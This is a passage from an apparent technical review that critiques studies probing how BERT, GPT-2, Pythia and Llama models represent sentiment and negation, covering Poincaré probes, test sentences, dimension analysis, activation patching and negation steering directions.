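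They also assume that words with stronger sentiment lie closer to their class point. Training doesn't require this either, because the vote depends on the difference between a word's distances to the two class points. A word that moves straight past the positive point keeps the full vote of 4 even as it gets further from that point. The vote would be a better measure of a word's sentiment than its closeness to either class point.

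### Accuracy on movie reviews

The training data came from Movie Review, a collection of review sentences that Pang and Lee published in 2005. Half the sentences are labeled positive and half negative, and they average 21 words. Chen and colleagues randomly split the collection into 8,528 sentences for training, 1,067 for development and 1,067 for testing.

The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each probe labelled correctly. For BERT's vectors, "trained" means training could move the class points, and "fixed" means the researchers set them in advance.

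| Vectors | Class points | Flat probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 9 | trained | 81.7 | 84.9 |
| BERT, layer 9 | fixed | 78.4 | 84.2 |
| BERT, layer 10 | trained | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| BERT, layer 10 | fixed | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| GloVe (static) | | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Word position only | | 48.4 | 48.4 |

For comparison, they trained a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions. It scored 79.7%. They write that both probes beat it, but the flat probe did so only with trained class points.

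The last row is a check on the probes. Vectors that encode only a word's position contain no information about sentiment, and neither probe did better than random guessing with them. Sentiment became readable later in BERT than grammar did, at around layer 9 of 12 compared with layer 7.

The GloVe row matters most for sentiment composition. GloVe vectors are static, so a probe on them can only add up fixed word scores, yet it still labels 76.7% of the sentences correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so GloVe achieves about three-quarters of the best BERT result's gain over guessing. Individual words evidently reveal the sentiment of most of these reviews, and a probe could reach a respectable accuracy without handling "not" properly.

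The remaining gap of about eight points can't be attributed to context alone either. BERT and GloVe had different training data and methods, so BERT's vectors may contain better information about individual words. BERT's context-free layer 0 would have been a closer comparison.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,067 test sentences, chance alone could shift each figure by about two percentage points in either direction. The Poincaré probe's 0.3-point gain from fixing the class points at layer 10 amounts to about three sentences. Chen and colleagues say on their code page that they don't fix the random seeds (the numbers that determine a training run's random choices), and they recommend doing several runs and reporting the mean and variance. The published table gives a single figure for each setting.

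### Whether the curvature helped

Fixing the class points lowered the flat probe's score by 3.3 points at layer 9 and 4.4 at layer 10, but hardly changed the Poincaré probe's. Chen and colleagues take this as a strong sign that BERT encodes sentiment in some special geometric way. They also ranked words by the difference between each word's distances to the two class points. The Poincaré probe's most positive words included "lively", "dazzling" and "wonderful". The flat probe's most positive words included "latch", "testify" and "fencing", and it ranked "useful" among the most negative. The Poincaré list is better, but it also has "documented" and "volumes" near the top.

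The comparison with fixed class points was not quite fair, though. The fixed points are 2 apart in the flat probe, so a word's vote can't exceed 2. In the Poincaré probe, they are 4 apart in hyperbolic distance, so a word's vote can reach 4. Training can move the points further apart when they aren't fixed, which might explain part of the flat probe's recovery.

The two probes also differ in more than curvature. The flat probe only multiplies by a matrix, whereas the exponential map adds a non-linear step, which no matrix can reproduce. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues gave the flat probe two matrices with a non-linear step between them and repeated the grammar test on layer 7. It recovered between 84.0% and 84.5% of the links, depending on the step, so the Poincaré probe, at 83.7%, no longer had an advantage. The altered flat probe also scored slightly higher on vectors without context,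 which suggests that it was learning a little grammar itself. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on sentiment, so it is unknown whether the Poincaré probe would keep its advantage there.

Later work gives more reasons for doubt. Alvarado warns that a plot of trained embeddings can show a hierarchy without showing how much the model relied on curvature, and recommends comparing the model with an otherwise identical flat one. Other researchers made this comparison with models that link images to captions, and the flat versions scored about as well and arranged their data similarly. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), an audit of hyperbolic models of the same type, found that the trained models used almost flat regions of the space, with distances distorted by at most 2.2%.

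It is also unclear why representing sentiment should take as much space as representing a tree. Chen and colleagues treat sentiment as a hierarchy with the two class points at the top and words arranged beneath them by strength, which is much simpler than a dependency tree or a dictionary of categories. *Busemann energy-based attention for emotion analysis in Poincaré discs* (2026) describes a model that places messages in a hyperbolic disc according to their emotion. The model came to represent each emotion as a direction, and the results suggested that emotions might fit a sphere or a torus (a ring shape) better than hyperbolic space.

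The Poincaré probe can still be used to study negation. A flat (Euclidean) probe would have worked too, because the test depends on whether the votes move in the right direction after an edit.

### The eight sentences

Chen and colleagues then changed the wording of a sentence to control its sentiment and plotted where the probe placed each word. They call this "lexically-controlled contextualization". The table lists the eight sentences from the main part of the paper.

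| Sentence | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| This is a good movie. | starting point | used for comparison |
| This is a truly awesome movie. | stronger praise | words lie closer to the class point |
| This is not a good movie. | negation | all words move closer to the negative point |
| This is a bad movie. | opposite adjective | all words move closer to the negative point |
| This is not a bad movie. | negation of a negative word | plotted, with no comment |
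| I do not mean that movie is not good. | double negation | failure |
| A movie like that is rare. | ambiguity | most words not clearly closer to either point |
| How can they possibly make a movie like that. | satire | correct |

The first four results are expected from a model that composes sentiment. The negated sentence is the most interesting of the four because every word in it, including "good", moved towards the negative point.

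BERT may still have detected "not" without applying it to "good", and the probe may have learned that sentences with "not" tend to be negative reviews. Ruling this out requires also testing "This is not a bad movie".

Chen and colleagues included that sentence, so their eight sentences contain a complete four-sentence design. They plotted it alongside the harder cases but discussed only the other three. It only had to be less negative than "This is a bad movie" to count as a success, and one could check this by comparing the two sentences' total votes.

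An appendix has six more sentences, each with a label:

- "This is an awesome movie" (positive)
- "This is an awful movie" (negative)
- "This is an extremely awful movie" (strongly negative)
- "I do not mean it is a good movie" (negation)
- "I have never seen a movie like that" (ambiguous)
- "You will carry on watching?" (satire)

The step from "good" to "truly awesome" changes the adjective and adds an adverb, so it can't separate their effects. Comparing "awesome" with "truly awesome", or "awful" with "extremely awful", would isolate the adverb's effect, but the main text doesn't make either comparison. Most of the movement between "good" and "truly awesome" may come from "awesome", since the ratings that Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected show that degree adverbs usually shift sentiment only slightly.

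### How much one plot can show

The experiment tests each type of edit on only one sentence or a few, so it is hard to tell a general pattern from an accident. The probe mislabels roughly one in six ordinary review sentences, so a wrong label on one double negation would not be surprising even if BERT usually handles double negation well. One correct label is no more reliable, since random guessing would be right half the time.

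Chen and colleagues judged the results from plots. They reduced the high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. They note that this distorts hyperbolic distances to some extent, so two words that look equally far from a class point in the plot may not be. Dashed lines mark words whose distances to the two class points don't differ significantly, but the paper gives no cut-off for significance. The probe computes an exact vote for every word and a probability for every sentence, so they could have reported these numbers instead.

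The experimenters also did not ask people to rate the sentences. This matters little for "This is a bad movie" but a lot for the harder cases, where the experimenters used their own reading as the correct answer.

### The double negation

Chen and colleagues write that BERT "fails at double negation" and suggest that its logic may be difficult for BERT. They assume that the two negatives cancel, so that "I do not mean that movie is not good" praises the film.

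The sentence doesn't clearly do that. It denies that the speaker meant something, as people do to correct a misunderstanding. The speaker could go on to say "I just mean it's too long", in which case the film might still be good, or "I mean it's a disaster". Readers could reasonably place the sentence anywhere from mildly positive to mildly negative, and a probe that rated it slightly negative might agree with many of them.

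The sentence "I do not mean that movie is not good" also has no partner that differs from it by one word. A fair comparison would include "I do not mean that movie is good" and "I mean that movie is not good", to show the effect of each negation alone. The closest sentence in the appendix is "I do not mean it is a good movie", which also changes the word order and the subject. If the probe places the original sentence near the negative point, the cause could be the second "not", the first one, or the whole phrase "I do not mean".

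The probe makes this worse by adding up one vote per word. The sentence has nine words, compared with five in "This is a good movie". If the other eight votes are each slightly negative, they can easily outweigh the vote for "good", and two of those eight words are "not".

The failure may come from the probe rather than from BERT. The probe reads one layer through matrices trained on about 8,500 review sentences, and few reviewers write "I do not mean that movie is not good", so BERT might represent the meaning in a way that the probe never learned to read. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, although a right answer does show that some usable information was there. Later studies have tested double negation with many more sentences and provide better evidence than this one plot.

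### The ambiguous sentence and the "satire"

Most of the words in "A movie like that is rare" ended up near neither class point, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable for an ambiguous sentence. But the sentence contains no strongly positive or negative word, so a model that merely added up word scores would probably put it near the middle too. The result is compatible with composition but is hardly evidence for it.

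The sentence labelled satire, "How can they possibly make a movie like that", has a similar problem. It is a rhetorical question. Satire criticises through irony or exaggeration, and a single exasperated question about a film doesn't amount to that. The question isn't clearly ironic either. An ironic remark such as "What a brilliant way to waste two hours" uses a positive word to express a negative opinion, so a model that relies on the literal meaning of the words will get it wrong. The rhetorical question has no positive word that could mislead the model.

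Phrases like "how can they possibly" may be common in complaints, in which case the probe could have placed the sentence correctly through that association alone. The question can also express admiration, such as for a film made on a tiny budget, so the correct answer depends on the context. The appendix's second example of satire, "You will carry on watching?", is another question without a positive word. Tests of irony need sentences whose literal sentiment is the opposite of the intended one, and researchers have since built large collections of them.

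Chen and colleagues describe this part of their study as "qualitative" and the work as a whole as exploratory, and they encourage readers to try other sentences. The eight sentences are useful illustrations of what a probe can display. The two best-known results, the failure on double negation and the success on satire, are the weakest evidence in the set about what BERT can and can't understand.

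### Replication

A result on BERT's base version is weak evidence about today's GPT-type models, which have far more layers, were trained on far more data, and use context differently.

The experiment would be easy to repeat on BERT, because Chen and colleagues published their trained probes and a notebook of runnable code in which anyone can type a sentence and see the plot. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the eight sentences, or a version with enough sentences per edit to measure how often the pattern holds.

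The closest successor to the 2021 probe is *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a different group. *PE* describes a method for explaining which groups of words led a model to its decision. The method uses a BERT model, a Poincaré ball with one class point per label, and sentences from the same source of movie reviews. It classifies a sentence from a single vector, which BERT computes from all the words for a marker at the start of the text, instead of adding up votes as the 2021 probe does.

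The 2021 experiment illustrates its method with "It was an interesting but somewhat draggy movie", labeled positive, and "It was a draggy but somewhat interesting movie", labeled negative. In the plots, the closeness of the words to the class point corresponds to their sentiment.

This pair is better controlled than most of the 2021 sentences. Apart from "a" and "an", the two sentences contain the same words, so an adding model would give them nearly the same score. Any reliable difference would have to come from how the words combine.

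The labels are less certain than they look, though, because people might well disagree about which film sounds better. In English, the part after "but" usually counts for more, which should favor "interesting" in the second sentence, while "somewhat" weakens whichever adjective follows it. This is also only one pair, again without human ratings, and it contains no negation, so it can't settle what happened to "This is not a bad movie".

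## Larger tests on the inside of models

The 2021 experiment tested each edit on one or a few sentences, and the researchers judged the results mostly from plots. Others have since run similar edits on hundreds or thousands of sentence pairs. Some train classifiers to read a property, such as negation, from a model's vectors. If a classifier succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the model might never use it. Other researchers change the vectors while the model is running and check whether its output changes, which is better evidence that the model uses the information.

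Both approaches can still confuse detecting "not" with applying it, which is the problem that the four-sentence design was meant to solve.

### Which numbers in a vector change

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for the dimensions (individual numbers) of a vector that change when a sentence is edited. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each type of edit. The negation pairs add "not" ("The project is successful" and "The project is not successful"). The intensifier pairs add a strengthening word ("The task is easy" and "The task is surprisingly easy"). Other pairs swap a word for its opposite ("She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam"), or swap "the" for "a".

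For each sentence, they took the vectors from BERT's last layer and averaged them over all the words, which gave one vector of 768 numbers. They then scored the importance of each dimension for each type of edit:

importance = 0.6 × W + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

W measures how consistently the dimension rises or falls between the two sentences of a pair. M measures how much information the dimension's value gives about which of the two sentences it came from. R is the weight a simple classifier gives the dimension, or zero if the classifier doesn't need it. Each part and the total range from 0 to 1.

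Dimension 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, which means it ranked at or near the top on all three measures, not that it classified 99.87% of sentences correctly. A classifier needed the 11 highest-scoring dimensions to reach 95% of the accuracy it had with all 768, so dimension 544 did not separate the sentences almost perfectly on its own.

| Edit | Highest importance score | Accuracy with all dimensions | Dimensions needed for 95% of that accuracy |
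|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "not" | 0.9987 | 99.25% | 11 |
| Swapping in an opposite | 0.99 | 97.75% | 8 |
| Adding an intensifier | 0.8911 | 99.25% | 19 |
| "The" to "a" | 1.0000 | 94.50% | 25 |

Karwa and Singh take the lower score for intensifiers as a sign that BERT encodes them more weakly than negation. But a classifier using all the dimensions recognised both equally well, so BERT may instead spread the information about intensifiers over more dimensions. The spread also varies between models. Four dimensions were enough for intensifiers in GPT-2, but 347 were needed in MPNet, a model related to BERT.

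The negation result shows only that a classifier can detect negation. The averaged vector includes the vector for "not", so a classifier can succeed by detecting that word alone. The edit with the highest score, "the" to "a", barely changes a sentence's meaning, which suggests that the method responds strongly to the presence of particular words. The intensifier result has the same weakness, since a classifier can succeed by detecting "surprisingly", whether or not the embeddings reflect that it strengthened "easy".

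The 25 most important dimensions for negation also separated the pairs of opposites with 89.5% accuracy. Karwa and Singh explain this by the link in meaning between negation and negative words. But the 25 most important dimensions for tense separated the negation pairs with 91% accuracy, although tense and negation have little to do with each other. And 25 dimensions picked using pairs of unrelated sentences separated present from past tense with 91.5% accuracy. Almost any 25 of BERT's dimensions seem to contain a lot of information about a sentence.

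Karwa and Singh also trained a new classifier for each comparison, so they did not check whether "not successful" moves the vector in the same direction as "unsuccessful". A stricter test would be to train a classifier on opposites such as "good" and "bad", then apply it without retraining to "not good" and "not bad".

### Learning to negate a verb

If BERT treats negation as a general operation, one function might turn the vector for any verb in a plain sentence into its vector in the negated sentence. In *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) tried to learn such a function for the large version of BERT. They used about 15,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia that differ by a negation, as in "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car".

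They trained a small network, the Negator, to turn the vector for "buy" in the plain sentence into its vector in the negated sentence. A second network, the Affirmator, learned the reverse. None of the verbs in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences, so the networks could not succeed by memorising verbs.

Kletz and colleagues compared the Negator's output with the verb's real vector in the negated sentence. They judged the match to be good because other pairs of vectors, such as those of two different words in the same sentence, were much less alike. But the verb's original vector is a better point of comparison:

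| Vector compared with the real negated one | Cosine similarity (1 is best) | Squared error (0 is best) | Difference in BERT's word predictions (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain verb's vector, unchanged | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The Negator's output | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

On all three measures, leaving the vector unchanged works better than applying the Negator. Adding "not" evidently changes a verb's vector only slightly, and the Negator distorts it more than that.

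The Negator did add something that looks like negation, though. Kletz and colleagues trained a probe to tell verbs in plain sentences from verbs in negated ones. The probe was right on about 96% of real vectors, and it classified 99.9% of the Negator's outputs as negated. The Negator marks a verb as negated more clearly than "not" does, but it also loses other information in the vector.

Kletz and colleagues then applied the Negator to verbs that were already negated. In logic, negating a statement twice restores it, so a true negation function should have produced the plain verb. The probe classified 99.9% of the results as negated, and they concluded that BERT's vectors represent negation incompletely. This conclusion is too strong, because the Negator was trained only to push plain verbs towards negation. Its failure to turn negated verbs back into plain ones is a result of that training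 and isn't evidence about BERT.

They also trained a Negator on the vectors from which BERT predicts a missing word, to see whether a stronger mark would improve BERT's answers. BERT completes "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog", with probability 0.83. Applying the Negator once lowered this to 0.72, and after five applications BERT's first choice was "person". For "Birds cannot", the probability of "fly" fell from 0.76 to 0.33 after one application, and after five the first choice was "property". In both examples, a stronger mark made the wrong answer less likely but did not produce a sensible one.

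### Why a mark for "not" isn't enough

Some simple algebra shows why a mark for "not" can't produce the right sentiment by itself. Suppose a word has the vector h, and a probe computes its sentiment score as s · h, where s is a fixed list of weights. If "not" adds the same vector d to every word it applies to, the new score is:

s · (h + d) = s · h + s · d

The last term doesn't depend on the word, so this is the adding model that the four-sentence design rules out. To lower "good" and raise "bad", the network needs a step in which the effect of "not" depends on the word that follows.

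In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found such a step in a recurrent network, an older type that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary in a vector called its state. They trained the network to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. As it read a review, words like "awesome" and "awful" moved its state back and forth along a line from negative to positive.

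"Not" worked differently. It pushed the state off the line, to a region where the next words had different effects. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated the change that "not" makes to the effect of a following word x as:

change = w · (J_not − J_0) x

Here the matrix J_0 describes how each word normally moves the state, J_not describes how each word moves it just after "not", and w converts a movement into a sentiment score. Because x is multiplied by the difference between the matrices, the change can be negative for "good" and positive for "bad".

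They calculated this change for 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. "Not" made the positive words count as more negative and the negative words as more positive. "Extremely" strengthened both groups, and "the" had almost no effect on either. The four-sentence design tests for the same pattern with two words instead of 200.

They also found that two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in how modifiers moved the state off the line, with words like "not" and "never" on one side and words like "very" and "extremely" on the other. This effect faded over the next five to ten words. "Not" therefore affects only nearby words in the model, although the words it applies to in a sentence depend on grammar rather than distance.

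These mechanisms added only a little accuracy. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each review, separating "not" from the word it modified, the network's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. The 2021 study's probe on static vectors also labelled most reviews correctly, although it had no way to handle negation.

### Finding a sentiment direction

The recurrent network learned its line from sentiment labels. GPT-type models are trained only to predict the next word, but they also have a sentiment direction, a line through the space of their internal vectors along which positive and negative text separate. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports one in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of GPT-type models.

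They started with artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", along with negative versions. They collected the model's vectors for the adjectives and used five methods to find a direction:

- Mean difference subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one.
- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without using the labels, then draws a line between the cluster centres.
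- Logistic regression trains a simple probe to tell positive from negative and uses its weights.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the vectors vary most.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping values along it changes the model's answers as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar. The cosine similarity between any two was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 between any of them and a random direction. K-means and PCA did not use the labels, so sentiment must be one of the main differences between these vectors. This is not very surprising, because the researchers chose adjectives that differ mainly in sentiment.

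They then tested negation on 27 examples, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". They compared each negated word's position along the sentiment direction in layers 1 and 10, and counted how many words had crossed to the other side. The table shows these results and those of a later test on Pythia.

| Method | Negated words that flipped (GPT-2 small) | Median size of the flip | Outputs flipped by patching (Pythia 1.4B) |
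|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 96% | 107% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% | 14.8% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 45% | 17.4% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | | | 0.6% |

With 27 examples, 78% is 21 words and 96% is 26. The negative word "doubt" moved towards positive after "not". If GPT-2 had simply treated "not" as a bad sign, "doubt" would have become even more negative. A general signal that "not" is present is therefore unlikely to explain such flips, which makes the 27 examples better evidence of composition than the thousands of pairs in the two BERT studies.

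However, the test compares the same word in two layers, not in two sentences. GPT-2's vectors change a lot between layers 1 and 10 for many reasons, and some words might drift towards the middle or across it even in a plain sentence. To rule this out, the researchers would need the layer 10 reading of "doubt" in a sentence like "I doubt it", which would make the test a real one-word edit.

On the same 27 sentences, the size of the flip ranged from 44% to 107%, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction. Researchers who use such a direction to choose between the reversal model and the shift model should therefore check that the answer holds for several directions.

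### Checking that the model uses the direction

The researchers used directional patching, a narrow form of activation patching, to test whether Pythia relies on the sentiment direction. Ordinary patching copies a whole vector from one run of the model into another, while directional patching copies only one number, the vector's position along the sentiment direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model's answer changes, that number must have affected it.

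They made 460 pairs from movie-review phrases labelled by Socher and colleagues, using only phrases that Pythia already classified correctly. They asked Pythia for each phrase's sentiment and patched one layer at a time. Patching the best layer along the DAS direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 12% to 17% for the other four directions.

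As expected, the DAS direction did best, since the researchers trained it to have this kind of effect. But they trained it on artificial reviews, and it still worked on phrases that people had written. The other methods' lower scores suggest that the direction along which positive and negative words differ most isn't quite the one the model uses to answer. Even with DAS, nearly half the answers did not change, so other parts of the model's vectors must also carry sentiment.

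The researchers also erased the DAS direction from every word at every layer of the larger Pythia 2.8B. They tested the model on reviews it had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Erasing the direction reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Erasing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

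They also erased the direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Accuracy still fell by 18 points, which was 36% of the model's margin above chance. The model apparently stores a phrase's sentiment at the comma after it and uses it later. Full stops behaved similarly, and they became more important as the researchers put more irrelevant text between an opinion and the question about it. With 22 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), patching the full stops changed the output 15% more than patching the opinions.

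When a one-word edit changes "good" to "not good", the vector for "good" may change less than the vector for "movie" or the full stop. An experimenter who reads sentiment only at the adjective could conclude that "not" had no effect, even though the model had stored the revised sentiment later in the sentence.

These interventions show that Pythia uses the direction to judge sentiment, but none of them tested negation specifically. The patched pairs are different phrases of equal length, not the same phrase with and without "not". The flips of negated words come from GPT-2 small, a different model. After attention has moved information between words, the model's feed-forward layers process each word's vector separately. The researchers suspected that these layers play a large part in negation but left the question open.

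### Patching 8,000 sentence pairs

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) tested which of GPT-2's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, combine a sentiment word with its context. Hatua built 8,000 sentence pairs covering 14 types of edit, including negation, intensifiers, double negation and sarcasm. He patched one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the sentiment reading from a probe on the final layer. The probe was right 95% of the time on held-out examples.

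Most types of edit had their largest effect in layer 11, and the rest had theirs in layers 0 to 2. Hatua had expected the middle layers to matter most, since earlier research placed much of a model's grammar processing there. He concluded that GPT-2 first detects sentiment words in its early layers and then combines them with context in its late layers, using the same mechanism for most kinds of context.

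The table gives seven of the 14 types, with the layer where patching had the largest effect.

| Type | Example of the edit | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | "incredible" to "abysmal" | 11 |
| Simple negation | "nice" to "not nice" | 11 |
| Sarcasm | "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather" | 11 |
| Multiple intensifiers | "utterly very adequate" to "just adequate" | 11 |
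| Intensity variation | "incredibly pleasant" to "a bit pleasant" | 2 |
| Intensity flip | "extremely spectacular" to "only slightly spectacular" | 1 |
| Double negation | "wasn't bad at all, actually decent" to "wasn't good at all, actually disappointing" | 1 |

The peak in layer 11 is probably a result of the method. The probe reads a vector from the output of layer 11, the final layer, so replacing that vector with the one from the other sentence changes the probe's result by the full difference between the two sentences. This happens with any edit, even if the model does nothing special in layer 11. Patching a little earlier should have a slightly smaller effect, because the model can still bring in information from the rest of the original sentence. Hatua's totals follow this pattern, rising steadily from 829 in layer 0 to 5,537 in layer 11.

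The first row of the table supports this explanation. The model doesn't need to combine words with their context to register a change from "incredible" to "abysmal", yet the effect of that change peaks in layer 11, as the effect of negation does. In a separate experiment, Hatua swapped positive words for negative ones and patched only the position of the changed word, and the effect peaked in layer 0. So the effect of the same kind of edit can peak at opposite ends of the model, depending on where the experimenter patches. An experiment would show that late layers handle negation only if the effect of adding "not" peaked later than the effect of swapping in an antonym under the same kind of patch.

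The three types that change only the strength of a statement are nearly the same edit, but they peak in layers 11, 2 and 1. If the peak layer showed where the model processes a kind of context, these three should peak in nearby layers.

The early peak for double negation is even less reliable. Hatua also reports that 13 of 15 types had nearly the same three most important layers, 9 to 11. But around half of the types peak in layers 0 to 2, and a type's peak layer must be among its top three. Both results can be true only if they are based on different measures. Hatua describes only 14 types. The count is probably 15 because one type, which turns statements like "would have been outstanding" into "was outstanding", appears on both the early and the late list.

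The sentences also have problems. The double-negation pair has only one negator in each sentence, so "wasn't bad" is a negated negative word, not a double negation. "Wasn't" also stays the same while "bad" becomes "good" and "actually decent" becomes "actually disappointing", so a model can get the answer from the last word without using "wasn't". One would expect an early peak if the model responded only to the change in evaluative words. Hatua gives a real double negation, "I don't think it's not good", in describing a smaller set of 1,000 test cases, but the layer results come from the 8,000 pairs.

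In the sarcasm pair, both sentences are sarcastic complaints about the weather, and the edit only replaces "amazing" with "decent", which weakens the literal praise. A pair that tested sarcasm would keep the words the same and change the situation, for example by putting "What amazing weather" after a sentence about a storm and after one about sunshine. The sarcasm result therefore doesn't show where, or whether, GPT-2 recognises sarcasm.

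Hatua reports the size of the effects but not their direction, though the direction could have made even these sarcasm pairs informative. If the model processes "Perfect, amazing weather" as literal praise, replacing "amazing" with "decent" should lower the sentiment score. If it detects the sarcasm, the score should rise, because the complaint is milder.

The negation pairs can't separate detection from application either, because they all negate positive words. Adding "not" also makes a sentence longer, so the words of the two sentences no longer line up, and Hatua does not explain how he matched them. The Pythia patching experiments avoided this problem by using pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens.

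### Where GPT-2 handles "not"

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, a second patching study of the same small model, located negation in a different place. It covers 12,000 pairs of plain and negated statements, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", from eight sentence templates. The strongest effects were in layers 4 to 6, and a few attention heads accounted for most of these effects. Attention heads are units within a layer that each move different information between words.

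These researchers patched only what the attention in one layer added to the last word's vector, rather than everything the model had built up by that layer. A late layer therefore had no automatic advantage, so the result is better evidence of where the computation happens than a peak in layer 11 is.

What those heads do is less clear, because the study's score is hard to interpret. For a target word t, the score is:

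score = log P(t | plain sentence) − log P(t | negated sentence)

The researchers treat a negative score as correct, because it means the model finds the target word more likely after the negation. But if the target word makes the plain sentence true, a good model should find it less likely after "not", which gives a positive score. On the template about capital cities, all the scores were positive, and the researchers counted every pair as a failure. The average score of 2.04 means that "not" typically made the target word about 7.7 times less likely, which is what a model that understands "not" should do if the targets were true completions.

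When the researchers switched off the most important attention heads, the average score rose on their own sentences but fell slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on 360 pairs from another dataset. The study supports the claim that attention in the middle layers affects GPT-2's response to negation, but it does not support a particular account of how.

### How larger models build "not Y"

Zhou and colleagues give a more detailed account based on larger models. They used prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and considered two ways a model could find an answer. In suppression, the model would gather words that fit X and make those that fit Y less likely. In construction, it would work out a new concept for "not Y" and look for words that fit it.

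To find out, they examined what the attention in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B added to the last word's vector. A technique called LogitLens translates this kind of addition directly into the words it makes more or less likely. When Y was "gas", the attention promoted "solid". When Y was "in Asia", it promoted "America", and when Y was "located near the ocean", it promoted "inland".

Another language model checked the results for the whole dataset. In more than 80% of examples, it found a word related to "not Y" among the ten words most strongly promoted by at least one middle layer. In a little over 30%, it found a word related to Y among the most suppressed words. Both counts peaked at layer 14, in the region where disabling attention damaged the model's answers most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

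This fits the algebra above. In the early layers, information about "not" moves onto the word it applies to, and the plain and negated vectors differ by roughly the same shift each time. Zhou and colleagues say that "not Y" at this stage may be little more than the sum of "not" and Y, and that a sum can't explain how the model reaches its answer. But the promotion of "solid" after "not gas" depends on both words, and it is the best evidence in these studies that a language model applies "not" to a particular concept.

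The evidence has limits because a related word will sometimes appear by chance among the ten promoted words in at least one of nine layers, and because the judge was a language model. Zhou and colleagues also looked for the parts of later layers that turn the new concept into an answer. They inspected about 20 examples by hand and found interpretable parts in eight.

Later layers can undo this step. Zhou and colleagues found that late attention promotes words associated with Y even after "not", so they cut off attention at the last word from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best layer in each model, but accuracy rose in all six models they tested.

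They also tested another model, OLMo 2, using versions saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then partly recovered. One explanation is that models quickly learn which words go together, such as "amphibian" and "frog", and only later learn when "not" should override the association.

### A direction for "not"

If models mark words as negated in a regular way, it should be possible to add or remove the mark. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that this is possible in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each language, the researchers took 150 pairs of negated and matching plain sentences and averaged the difference between the model's vectors for the two. They then asked the model to translate new sentences, and either added this average difference to the vectors of the original sentence or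 subtracted it from them.

Adding the direction made the models insert a negation when translating English sentences without one in 87% to 99% of cases. Subtracting it removed the negation in 77% to 95% of cases. Random directions of the same kind almost never had either effect. A translation counted as a success only if it was also in the right language, did not repeat itself, and kept the rest of the content, so the intervention was not just breaking the models' output.

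The English direction could also add and remove negation in Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, with success rates from 48% to 100%. French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb and Chinese uses a single character before it, so the direction can't just encode the English word "not".

In three of the models, the researchers also found a single sparse feature with much the same power. Sparse features come from a separate network that breaks a model's vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Gemma's feature responded mainly to negation words, Llama's to the words they apply to, and Qwen's to both. Gemma's pattern fits quite well with detecting "not", Llama's with marking what it covers, and Qwen's with doing both.

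Most of these results don't require the model to work out what a negated phrase means. To translate "He is not happy with the price", a model only has to notice the negation and include one in the translation. On the main test set, the researchers measured success by looking for negation words in the output. These results are compatible with the model only marking the phrase as negated.

But a smaller result suggests that the direction affects more than the word "not". In 44 cases, the models had translated a Chinese negation with an English word of opposite meaning or with a prefix, such as "unwilling", instead of "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68.2%), for example by turning "unwilling" into "want". These translations had no "not" to delete, so reversing them required a different word.

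### The same question with sentiment words

The prompts in these studies of negation are about facts, abilities and everyday actions. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) used sentiment words instead. They tested GPT-2, a small Pythia model and Llama-3.2-1B on two kinds of prompt. One is "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which the model should continue with "bad". The other ends in "This movie is not", which it should continue with "good". They built 200 word pairs for each kind of prompt, half going from positive to negative and half from negative to positive.

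They measured how much each attention head pushed the model towards the right word and away from the wrong one. In GPT-2, a head in layer 7 passed on the label "Negative", which helped the model predict "bad" in the first prompt. A head in layer 10 copied "good" from the earlier sentence, which pushed the model towards the wrong word. When the prompt contained "not", the roles mostly reversed, and the copying head helped.

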